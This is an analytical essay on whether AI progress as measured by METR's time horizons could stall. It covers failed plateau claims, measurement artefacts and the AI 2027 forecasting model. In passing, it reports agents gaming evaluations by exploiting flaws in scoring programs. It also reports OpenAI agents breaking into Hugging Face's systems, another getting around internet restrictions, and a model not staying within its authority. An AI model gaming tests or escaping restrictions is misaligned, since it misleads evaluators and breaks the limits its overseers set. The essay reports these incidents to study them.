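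Unlike anyone watching real AI companies, the observer in this model sees every idea when it arrives and knows the original rate, the size of the possible acceleration, and that any acceleration began with the first idea. Li and colleagues expect that an observer who did not know the original rate would need about 1.59 times as many ideas, but they have not proved this. They also warn that their error rates do not apply to an observer who tests again after each idea or does not know when the change began. Both are usually true of anyone looking for a stall.

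Part of the result also applies to slowdowns. The gap between new models and the old horizon trend again grows steadily, so the time needed to recognise a slowdown is proportional to its size raised to the same power, −2/3. A slowdown half as large takes about 1.6 times as long to recognise, or slightly more when there are only a few models.

If each idea lengthens the wait for the next by the same factor, an observer needs exactly as many ideas to tell slowing progress from steady progress as to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. Rescaling the waiting times turns one comparison into the other. But the ideas take longer to arrive when progress is slowing. If each idea raises capability by 1%, the 130 needed would take about 11 months, compared with 6.6 months when progress is accelerating. If each idea doubles capability, the nine needed would take more than twelve years, compared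 with 17 months.

An observer would not have to wait that long, because a lack of new ideas is also evidence of a stall. If ideas arrive at random at a steady average rate, there is only a 5% chance that the next one takes more than three times the average wait. In the paper's illustration, ideas that each raise capability by 1% arrive about every two days on average, so a week without one would already be suspicious. Ideas that double capability arrive every 4.5 months on average, so after a full stop the observer would need about 13 months without one to be equally suspicious.

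Outsiders are closer to the second case because they see models instead of individual ideas. Each release combines many improvements, and METR's measurements are too noisy to show a gain of 1%. A company that tracks the effect of each change to its training methods could notice much sooner that improvements had stopped.

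## What happened when people announced a plateau?

Outsiders have announced a plateau several times since 2024, and each claim can be checked against later models. In the best documented one, a preprint of 9 February 2026, Ge and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

### An inflection point in June 2025

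Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had compared its exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and they objected that it had dismissed other shapes without publishing numbers. They fitted a logistic curve, using a program to find the ceiling, steepness and inflection date that minimised the squared errors, with each error measured in minutes.

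Measuring errors in minutes gave the newest models most of the influence on the fitted curve. According to the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's original suite put o3 at 92 minutes, Grok 4 at 110, GPT-5 at 137 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 162. Plotted in minutes, these four points lie close to a straight line rising about ten minutes a month. A logistic curve is also nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit put the inflection point among these four.

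A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. That date, 6 June, falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, and linear interpolation between their horizons gives about 103 minutes. The ceiling is therefore about 205 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

Earlier models had little effect on this curve. If it has that ceiling and inflection date and passes through GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon, it comes within about ten minutes of the horizons of the other three models from 2025. But it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, when METR had measured about five minutes. In minutes, that error is smaller than missing GPT-5's horizon by ten minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so under its method the error would be as large as giving GPT-5 a horizon of less than ten minutes.

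Giving recent models more weight is reasonable for someone who suspects a recent change, but it leaves very few data points. Across the four horizons from 2025, the doubling time was about eight and a half months. If models scatter around the trend by 0.6 doublings, as in the earlier illustration, that slope is only 1.1 standard errors below a trend of three doublings a year. The slope is also almost indistinguishable from METR's original seven-month trend.

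### How the implied ceiling fared

Seven weeks before the preprint appeared, METR had published a horizon above the implied ceiling of 205 minutes. According to the log on its page, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. The model's horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, about 40% above the ceiling. But the forum essay *How to game the METR plot* gives the lower end of the 95% confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes, so this one model could not refute the curve.

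METR added the next leader, Claude Opus 4.6, to its page eleven days after the preprint, at about 12 hours. By then METR had changed its task suite. The new tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, so a fair comparison also has to raise the ceiling of three and a half hours. Raising it by the larger percentage gives about 5 hours 20 minutes, which is just inside Claude Opus 4.6's interval, whose lower bound is about 5 hours. But Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May, had a lower bound of 8.5 hours. Three months after the preprint, measurement error could therefore no longer reconcile the ceiling with METR's estimates, even after this generous adjustment.

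Linear growth, which Ge and colleagues also considered possible, was no more accurate as a forecast. At the 2025 pace of ten minutes a month, or about 15 minutes on the new suite, it would have taken more than two years after GPT-5.1 Codex Max for a model to reach 12 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about three months.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay from May 2026, ranked the fit first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. The runners-up were each year's solar power forecasts, which showed installations levelling off, and United Nations projections, which repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising. The comparison suits the single sigmoid, but the paper also contained a second model with a later date.

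### Base models and reasoning

The second model is the two-part one described earlier, with separate S-curves for base models and reasoning. Ge and colleagues fitted it to agents' successes and failures on METR's tasks rather than to the time horizons calculated from them. It puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The inflection point for reasoning is 6 June 2026. In this model, reasoning became the main source of progress just as base models were levelling off, and was itself due to level off soon.

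They also tried the same two-part structure with exponentials and with splines, which are flexible curves made by joining short polynomial pieces. The table gives the errors they reported and the square root of each, which is roughly the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What it was fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
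| Two-part model, sigmoids | Task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | Task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has the smallest error largely because it is the only curve in the table fitted to minimise this error. The two-part exponential in the last row could have matched METR's curve, since it reduces to a plain exponential when the contribution of reasoning is close to zero. Its error was eight times as large as METR's because it was fitted to optimise something else. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason, and add that their models have more parameters than METR's and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

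The two-part model has to be tested on later data than the single sigmoid, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If the 2025 horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would reach six or seven hours by then. Reasoning would have been at about half its ceiling, so if base models had nearly levelled off, the overall horizon could at most have doubled again. The ceiling would then be roughly 12 to 14 hours on the original suite, or about 20 hours on TH1.1 with the same generous conversion. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a work week, twice that. This is also evidence against the two-part model, but it is weaker than the evidence against the single sigmoid because the November estimate comes from a third suite, TH2.

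### Could a breakthrough have saved the trend?

Ge and colleagues offered a competing hypothesis, not a forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible, listed the weaknesses of their own method, and said that a new breakthrough could restore growth. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, replaces the question in the original title with the statement that AI capabilities "Are Not Increasing Exponentially". In the abstract, Ge and colleagues still say that they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and they call for better ways to evaluate forecasts of AI.

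The exception for breakthroughs makes the hypothesis hard to test. Companies improve their methods all the time, so after any period of growth someone can pick out an improvement and call it the breakthrough. The hypothesis makes different predictions from a plain exponential only if people specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

One good test of the two-part model is to run each new AI model with and without reasoning, which METR or an AI company could do. In the two-part model, base models had reached half their ceiling in November 2024, so the best horizon without reasoning could at most double after that. If horizons without reasoning had instead grown several-fold, base models would not have levelled off and the two-part model would be wrong. If they had stayed nearly flat while the full agents improved, growth would have depended on reasoning, and further growth would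 depend on what came after reasoning.

The timing of gains could also help. If companies adopt a new technique at different times, each company's models should start improving faster when it does so. A plain exponential gives no reason to expect this pattern. But the test requires companies to disclose how they trained their models, and each company has so few models that noise could easily hide the pattern.

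Another way to compare the two curves is to fit them without the most recent models and see which one predicts those models better. Epoch AI used this method in April 2026 to find the acceleration that it attributed to reasoning models. The result supports the half of the two-part account that says reasoning drove much of the growth, but reasoning had not yet started to run out, as the other half claims.

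Growth may also fit neither description well. If AI systems now do much of the research that produces their successors, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, growth may continue through many small improvements rather than a single breakthrough. Removing one technique would then have little effect, but growth would still depend on how much research AI could do.

### Diminishing returns in late 2024

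Earlier, in late 2024, there were reports of diminishing returns from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Ge and colleagues recall that, before companies began training models to reason, many researchers believed capabilities were reaching a plateau.

OpenAI had already made the alternative public by releasing o1-preview that September. In December it demonstrated o3, and Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that the benchmark results were well beyond what people had expected. When METR tested o3 the following April, the model had by far the longest time horizon yet measured.

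The reports may well have been right about pretraining. The two-part model, fitted more than a year later, places the inflection point of base models in the same month, and forecasters who rejected claims of a plateau in 2025 agreed that pretraining was yielding smaller gains than before. The mistake was to infer that overall capability would stop rising.

The same distinction matters for Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress who wrote the essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and he credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters that work alongside the language model. Even if he is right, such progress can still lead to superhuman coding, because the milestone doesn't depend on which part of the system does the work.

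### The disappointment over GPT-5

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some people claimed that AI had hit a wall. Much of the disappointment came from comparing one product with very high expectations. But METR found that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 49% longer than that of o3, released less than four months earlier. That is a doubling time of about six and a half months, slightly shorter than in METR's long-run trend. The 80% horizon rose more slowly, from 20 minutes to 25.

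Some commenters on tdo's post made the narrower point that these figures were behind *AI 2027*, whose accelerating curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. One thought it inconceivable that a model released in 2025 would have eight times GPT-5's horizon. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, was 75%, when *AI 2027* had expected 85% by the end of August. These were fair criticisms of the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had only about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. But growth that falls well short of an accelerating forecast can still be as fast as before, in which case it hasn't stalled.

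*Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a reply to claims that AI was hitting a wall, argued that there would be many ways forward even if current methods did hit one. It quotes the investor Paul Graham, who found that AI insiders believed they needed several new discoveries to reach human-level AI, and expected to make them because they had made discoveries so often before. This is also a forecast from a trend, but the trend is in discoveries, which nobody has measured as carefully as time horizons.

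### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, drew a more careful conclusion from GPT-5. At the start of 2025, he thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress, with horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

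He expected horizons to keep growing rather than plateau, with a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. They had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, but he thought o3 might have been a one-off jump, with growth since then closer to its historical rate. He took the 2025 results as evidence for continued fast progress, and against the idea that AI had reached the top of a sigmoid soon after GPT-4.

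Even this proved too slow. A horizon that started at GPT-5's level and doubled every 170 days would have reached about 16 hours by METR's November 2026 update, or 24 hours after conversion to TH1.1, but METR estimated about 40 hours. Greenblatt had already changed his mind by March, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering. He put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost twice his previous estimate.

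Several models in a row had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. He had also seen agents complete programming projects that would take people months or years, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. These projects were large, but their results were easy and cheap to check, and they needed no new ideas. An agent can write its own tests for such a project, run them and fix what fails, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt had expected 50% horizons on this kind of work to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times.

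He tested this on two software projects that he estimated would each take people 3 to 30 years. Agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which ones to pursue.

His revision therefore includes evidence for a possible future stall. He thought that agents' judgement was improving much more slowly than their general skills. He suggested that, outside heavily trained areas, judgement might depend mainly on pretraining, where progress was perhaps two or three times slower than in AI overall. Weak judgement of this kind was already the main obstacle in his own attempts to automate safety research.

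Like Greenblatt, Cotra underestimated progress in 2026, and within about a month she found her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, well below what METR later found at Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected too much at the start of 2025 and too little at the end. Both times his opinion followed the latest models, and one or two releases can easily move a forecast too far.

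### Why the next alarm could still be right

All three announcements of a plateau relied on narrow evidence. In 2024, people took the limits of a single method to be limits of AI as a whole. In reaction to GPT-5, they judged a trend by one product. The S-curve of February 2026 depended mainly on a few models from a seven-month period. This is a good reason to distrust the next announcement if its evidence is just as narrow.

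But the three failed announcements are not three independent pieces of evidence that AI progress is unlikely to stall. Reasoning models kept the trend going after the first, and further training in reasoning probably accounts for much of the growth after the second and part of the growth after the third. If reasoning had not worked, all three announcements might have looked right. Their failure mainly shows that one large technique became available in time and kept producing gains for longer than some people expected.

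A trend can outlast several warnings of a plateau before it stalls, so someone who dismisses every warning can be right several times before being wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which kept rising because a new kind of engine, such as the jet, took over when the previous one reached its limits. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster plane.

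The essay recommends Lindy's law to people who think they cannot predict AI progress from its causes. This is the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that is *T* years old has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another *t* years. If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance that it would end within two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

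The result depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. The essay also says to count from the trend's last change, and METR's trend became steeper in 2024. By that count the trend was about two years old, and the chance of another change within two years was 50%. That change could be a further acceleration, so 50% is not the probability of a stall. Still, someone who relies on the rule cannot treat a stall as very unlikely just because earlier predictions of one failed.

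Naam's warning, the most recent, also uses different evidence. He doubts that METR's time horizons measure progress on real work, so later horizons can't settle whether he is right, although they did refute the February 2026 S-curve. Only further records of real work can do that.

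## Can the measurements hide a stall or imitate one?

Even on the work that METR measures, the published trend can bend when agents are still improving at the same rate, and it can keep rising after their progress has slowed. The error may come from the tasks, the statistics, or limits on which models people outside the companies can test.

### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

METR can estimate an agent's horizon only if the agent fails some tasks and completes others. If an agent completed every task in the suite, raising the horizon *h* in METR's formula would always make that record more likely, so the best estimate of *h* would be infinite. Epoch AI likewise says that benchmarks in general can compare models only when scores fall in the middle of the range, and that models now pass through that range too quickly to show whether progress is speeding up or stalling.

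TH1.1 reached this point in the spring of 2026. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and none was longer than 30 hours. Suppose those five tasks each take 20 hours and β is 0.86. An agent with a true horizon of 100 hours would complete 80% of such tasks on average, and one with a horizon of 1,000 hours would complete 97%. The average difference over five tasks is less than one task, although the second agent is a year ahead at the November pace. The weaker agent has a one-in-three chance of completing all five. On TH1.1, a stall at 100 hours would therefore look much the same as continued growth to 1,000.

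Faulty tasks can produce a false plateau. If a mistake in the instructions or the scoring made one of the five tasks impossible, no agent could complete more than 80% of them. Judged on those tasks alone, every later agent would seem to have a horizon of about 100 hours. METR says in its January note on the limits of the measure that if 2% of tasks were broken, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

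### Longer tasks with less certain lengths

METR's remedy was TH2, with its longer and more open-ended tasks. Where METR had no human times, it estimated the difficulty.

METR could hardly have timed people on all the long tasks. One attempt at a one-month task takes 167 hours, so four attempts at each of four such tasks would take 2,672 hours. That is more than the total time people spent on all the attempts behind METR's original paper.

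The estimates are rough. For its March note on modelling assumptions, METR compared estimates with successful human attempts on older tasks and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Independent errors of that size partly cancel, so with 25 estimated tasks the average error would be only about 0.3 doublings.

An error in the same direction on every long task is more serious. Suppose the timed tasks have the right lengths, the estimated ones are all listed at half their true length, and the best agents move from the first group to the second over one year. Three real doublings would then appear as two, a false slowdown of a third. If the estimates were twice too long, the three doublings would appear as four. Once the best agents had moved entirely to estimated tasks, the measured growth rate would be right again. METR's Tom Cunningham raised this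 worry about TH2's predecessors, where most of the longer tasks also had no human times, so METR may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Even random errors in task length inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose length METR overestimated. This makes growth look too fast. METR tried to correct for it by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggested that removing the noise would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

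METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Because every horizon rises, they change by at most 15%, or 0.2 doublings, relative to one another. He found the doubling time robust, but that may not hold for TH2 if a larger share of its tasks have estimated lengths than the 29% in TH1.1.

Kinniment and colleagues ran robustness checks on the new results. Two kinds of check are especially useful for detecting a stall. One is to leave out the estimated tasks and see whether the slope changes. The other is to run old models on the new tasks, as with any change of suite, but this gets harder with time. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

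Better timing also cannot settle what a long time horizon means. METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained, but people who work on something for months usually do it with others. METR says there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone, because its suite had no tasks that involved interacting with a person. Two careful teams could build different suites of month-long tasks and get different trends, one of which might show a stall.

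### A better model with a shorter horizon

The analysis can distort the trend even when the tasks stay the same. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep success curves. This made the curves too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Comparing a corrected horizon with an uncorrected one from a few months earlier could therefore understate growth by that much, or about five weeks of progress at the November pace.

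A model's measured horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because two numbers, *h* and β, have to describe the whole success curve. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the curve to be shallow. Removing them makes it steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

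A new model that had only stopped making careless mistakes could therefore appear to be worse than its predecessor. The 80% horizon would show the improvement, since it nearly doubled in the same experiment, to more than two hours. If the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon rises, the most likely explanation is a change in the shape of the curve, and it would be wrong to report a stall.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of curve because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Older models' horizons change less. Switching to a better method is harmless if METR recalculates every model, but mixing methods would create an artificial bend in the trend at the newest models, where people look for a slowdown.

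### What to do with runs in which the agent cheats

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs before METR finalizes their scores.

When an agent cheats on a run, METR can count the run as a failure, leave it out, or let the passing score stand. If an agent honestly completes four runs out of ten, cheats on three and fails three, its success rate is 40%, 57% or 70% respectively. METR's success curves are so shallow that the difference between 40% and 70% corresponds to a fourfold difference in the horizon.

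For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026, the difference was much larger. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The lowest figure is below the 16 hours that METR had published for Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier. The highest is four doublings above Mythos Preview's figure, or more than a year of progress. The two larger figures are far beyond what TH1.1 could measure, so the shortage of long tasks made the disagreement worse.

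No way of scoring a run in which the agent cheated is clearly correct. Keeping the score rewards agents for finding flaws in the test. Counting the run as a failure is reasonable if the goal is to learn what work an agent can be trusted with, but the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the run out assumes that agents cheat on tasks at random, when they may well cheat most on the ones they cannot do.

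If each new model cheated more often than the last, strict scoring would make growth look too slow, and lenient scoring could hide a real stall. Using the same scoring rule for every model would not fix this. METR would also have to publish how often each model cheats, so that readers could see whether the trend depends on cheating.

### Do equal doublings mean equal progress?

The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, described at the beginning, comes from a reanalysis of TH1.1 in October 2026. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's formula with

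log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the agent's ability, and *f* converts the human time for a task into its difficulty for AI. METR's version assumes that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline that could take any smooth shape that never fell, and they gave all 26 models the same *f* and the same β. They then predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The spline did better than a straight line on all twelve of their accuracy measures, mostly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

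At an agent's 50% horizon the left side of the equation is zero, so α equals β × f(log h). It follows that

growth rate of h = (yearly rise in α) / (β × slope of f at h)

The horizon therefore grows faster where *f* is flatter, even if ability rises at a constant rate. Suppose the horizon normally doubles every four months, and *f* is only a quarter as steep between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon would pass through that range, which is nearly four doublings, in about four months instead of 16. Growth would then return to normal, but the chart would look as if a burst of progress had ended in a slowdown. If *f* were twice as steep above 40 hours as below, doublings would start to take eight months instead of four, just as they would if the pace of progress had really halved.

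METR's published trend is less affected by this than the argument suggests. METR's method draws a straight line through the flat stretch, so it doesn't reproduce the sudden burst. When Nguyen and Fithian put their ability scores on METR's scale, the scores almost matched METR's horizons and explained 99.6% of their variation. METR may in effect have been measuring ability and expressing it in hours. The flat stretch is therefore a weaker explanation for the fast growth of 2024 than it first seems.

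This agreement holds because *f* is close to a straight line over most of TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for it to stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours, the range TH2 was built to cover. Plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time would show whether the line bends there. If horizons slowed while ability scores kept rising at the old rate, the slowdown would come from the conversion into hours rather than from the agents.

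### Training towards the tasks that METR measures

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to achieve longer time horizons. That gives them a reason to train models on the kinds of task METR uses. They can do so without METR's own tasks, because any task a computer can grade can be used for training. METR admits that it would in effect have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do to stop its own tasks from overstating real-world ability.

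About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, including the few research tasks that greatly raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of these tasks every time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. The gain was probably real, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model was also very good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. But this gain in one kind of work raised the estimate for software tasks as a whole.

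Training of this sort can hide a stall. If companies put more and more effort into checkable programming tasks, METR's horizons could keep rising after progress on other engineering work had slowed. The best protection against this is to compare the horizons with records of real work, such as OpenAI's.

A change in a company's priorities can make continued progress look like a stall. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6.2 Astra for projects such as valuation spreadsheets and investment memos. In OpenAI's results, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If a company used all its improvements to make models cheaper, their time horizons would not grow, although the company could later spend the savings on more capable models.

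### Pauses and withheld releases

METR publishes horizons only for public models, and not for all of those. In summer 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had no estimate for, and warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In METR's investigation at Anthropic, the acceleration was much clearer once the data included unreleased models.

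OpenAI held back its progress several times in 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. In September OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, and their use with tools, after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

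These interruptions were too short to show in the public trend. GPT-6 Astra came out at the beginning of September and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later, in mid-November. At the November pace, that gap equals about two thirds of a doubling, which is close to the ordinary scatter between models. Other companies were also releasing models, and METR's trend follows the best model from any company. But if the leading companies had all stopped for a year, the chart would have looked the same as if their methods had stopped working.

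The difference should become visible in the models inside the companies, and later in the ones they release:

| What happened | Internal models during the gap | Next public model | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company withheld releases but continued research | Keep improving | Back on the old trend | Old rate |
| Company paused training | Stay about the same | Below the old trend by the length of the pause | Old rate |
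| Methods stopped working as well | Improve slowly or not at all, despite training | Below the old trend | Lower rate |

After six months of withheld releases, for example, the next public model should have a horizon about three times as long as the last one. A pause in training is harder to tell from a technical stall, because the first model after either one would be behind the old trend. Outsiders would need several more models to see whether growth had returned to its old rate, unless the company published internal results.

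In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi explains that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The data include an unreleased model that is clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the time horizons of public models stopped growing while unreleased base models kept improving like this, a withheld release would be a more likely explanation than a failure of pretraining.

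Perplexity alone would be a poor warning sign of a stall. It hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons grew from 3.5 minutes to about six hours because of training done after pretraining. Someone watching only perplexity would have reported a stall during one of the fastest periods of growth on record. Scores also depend on how a model splits text into pieces, which makes it hard to compare companies' models, and OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement.

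The timing of a slowdown can also help distinguish a deliberate pause from a technical stall. Naam notes that OpenAI reports its agents' success on real research tasks month by month. A pause should flatten that series around the announced dates, whereas a technical stall need not begin or end on them. Progress can also slow without a formal pause if staff move to other work. OpenAI recorded 77% more weeks of work on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because existing researchers had switched to it, and the increase sped up after the Hugging Face incident. Some of that time would otherwise have gone into making models more capable.

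A company's claim that it is holding models back for safety is weak evidence that they are still improving, because a company whose models had stalled might prefer to give the same explanation. An outside evaluator with access to internal test scores, as METR had at Anthropic, could check whether the unreleased models were better than the released ones.

Withholding a model from the public also does not necessarily delay the Automated Coder, because that milestone depends on what a company can use internally. But OpenAI's September pause covered the use of its most capable models with tools. Without tools, a model cannot work as a coding agent for OpenAI's own researchers, so a long pause of that kind would slow their research.

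## How have forecasting models represented a stall?

Anyone forecasting a date for superhuman coding has to decide how much progress might slow before then. In a quantitative model, forecasters can include a slowdown as one possible value of a parameter, leave it to the uncertainty around the result, or exclude it from the start. Two models can therefore extend the same METR trend but differ greatly in how much they allow for a stall.

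### Three growth curves in the AI 2027 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to predict when the superhuman coder of the *AI 2027* scenario will arrive. The simpler method starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculates when the horizon will reach the length required for a superhuman coder. A program repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the required horizon, the current doubling time and several other quantities at random from ranges that the forecasters chose. The forecast is the resulting spread of dates.

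Each run also draws one of three growth curves:

| Growth | Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | the same time as the last | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential | 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential | 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

If the first doubling takes *t₁* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

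t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

months, or simply n × t₁ when *d* is 1. Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, which is close to Jurkovic's median requirement of one and a half work months. Lifland's median requirement was ten work years, or about 16 doublings. With a first doubling of four months (their median was 4.5), the three curves give these times:

| Growth | 10 doublings | 16 doublings | In the long run |
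|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 40 months | 64 months | Grows at a constant rate |
| Superexponential | 26 months | 33 months | Infinite after 40 months |
| Subexponential | 64 months | 144 months | Keeps growing, ever more slowly |

As 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, the total time for the superexponential curve's doublings approaches 4/0.1, or 40 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in the time that the exponential curve needs for ten doublings.

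The subexponential curve has no ceiling to match. Solving the formula for the horizon gives

h = 15 minutes × (1 + t/40)^7.3

where *t* is the number of months since the start. This grows without limit, so every subexponential run passes any finite requirement if it continues for long enough. The tenth doubling takes 9.4 months, which is a marked slowdown but a gradual one. Lifland and Jurkovic's 10% is thus the weight they gave to a lasting slowdown of one particular size, and the probability of a plateau in this part of the model is zero.

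The program speeds up progress in every run, including the subexponential ones, to account for AI's help with research. Horizons can therefore grow faster than exponentially even in a run that drew the exponential curve. An update in May 2025 also let runs switch to superexponential growth later, with a probability that rose with the horizon. About a quarter of runs started with superexponential growth.

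The forecast leaves out some causes of a stall by assuming no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. If companies agreed to pause for two years and superhuman coding arrived two years late as a result, the delay would not be evidence against the model.

### A second method, with gaps that always close

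Lifland put more weight on the other method, which first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks for AI. That score is roughly the level of the best human. The method then adds the time needed to get from that score to doing real work at an AI company.

This method does include a logistic curve, which Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to the best RE-Bench scores over time. They drew its ceiling at random from a bell curve centred on 2.0, whose standard deviation was 0.25, so a ceiling below 1.5 had a probability of about 2%. They reported that the choice of ceiling made little difference to the date, but they had tested only ceilings within this range. The fit informed their judgement but was not used directly in the simulation, which relied on date ranges that each forecaster had set by hand. The ceiling also applied to a benchmark score, which can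 reach its maximum while agents keep improving.

The remaining gaps include handling large codebases, working without feedback and becoming cheap enough to run in many copies. Working without feedback comes closest to the barrier that open-ended tasks might pose. To close this gap, an AI has to complete projects from a vague description, with no tests provided. Lifland's median estimate for the time this would take was 6 months, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic's median was 3 months, while forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave about 18.

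The model represents each of these gaps with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Lifland's range implies about a 3% chance that learning to work without feedback would take more than ten years at the 2024 pace of progress. A barrier in this model can therefore last a very long time, but every run eventually crosses it.

The second method also includes a slowdown in inputs. It halves compute growth from 2029, on the grounds that companies will struggle to keep raising their spending if superhuman coding has not arrived, and it slows the growth of the human research workforce from about 2028. Neither change affects the runs in which the milestone arrives by 2027.

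### The dispute over superexponential growth

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. The forecasters had given this curve 40% or 45% of the weight with fairly little argument. They replied in December with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They conceded that their original reasoning had been underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given the curve more weight than 45%.

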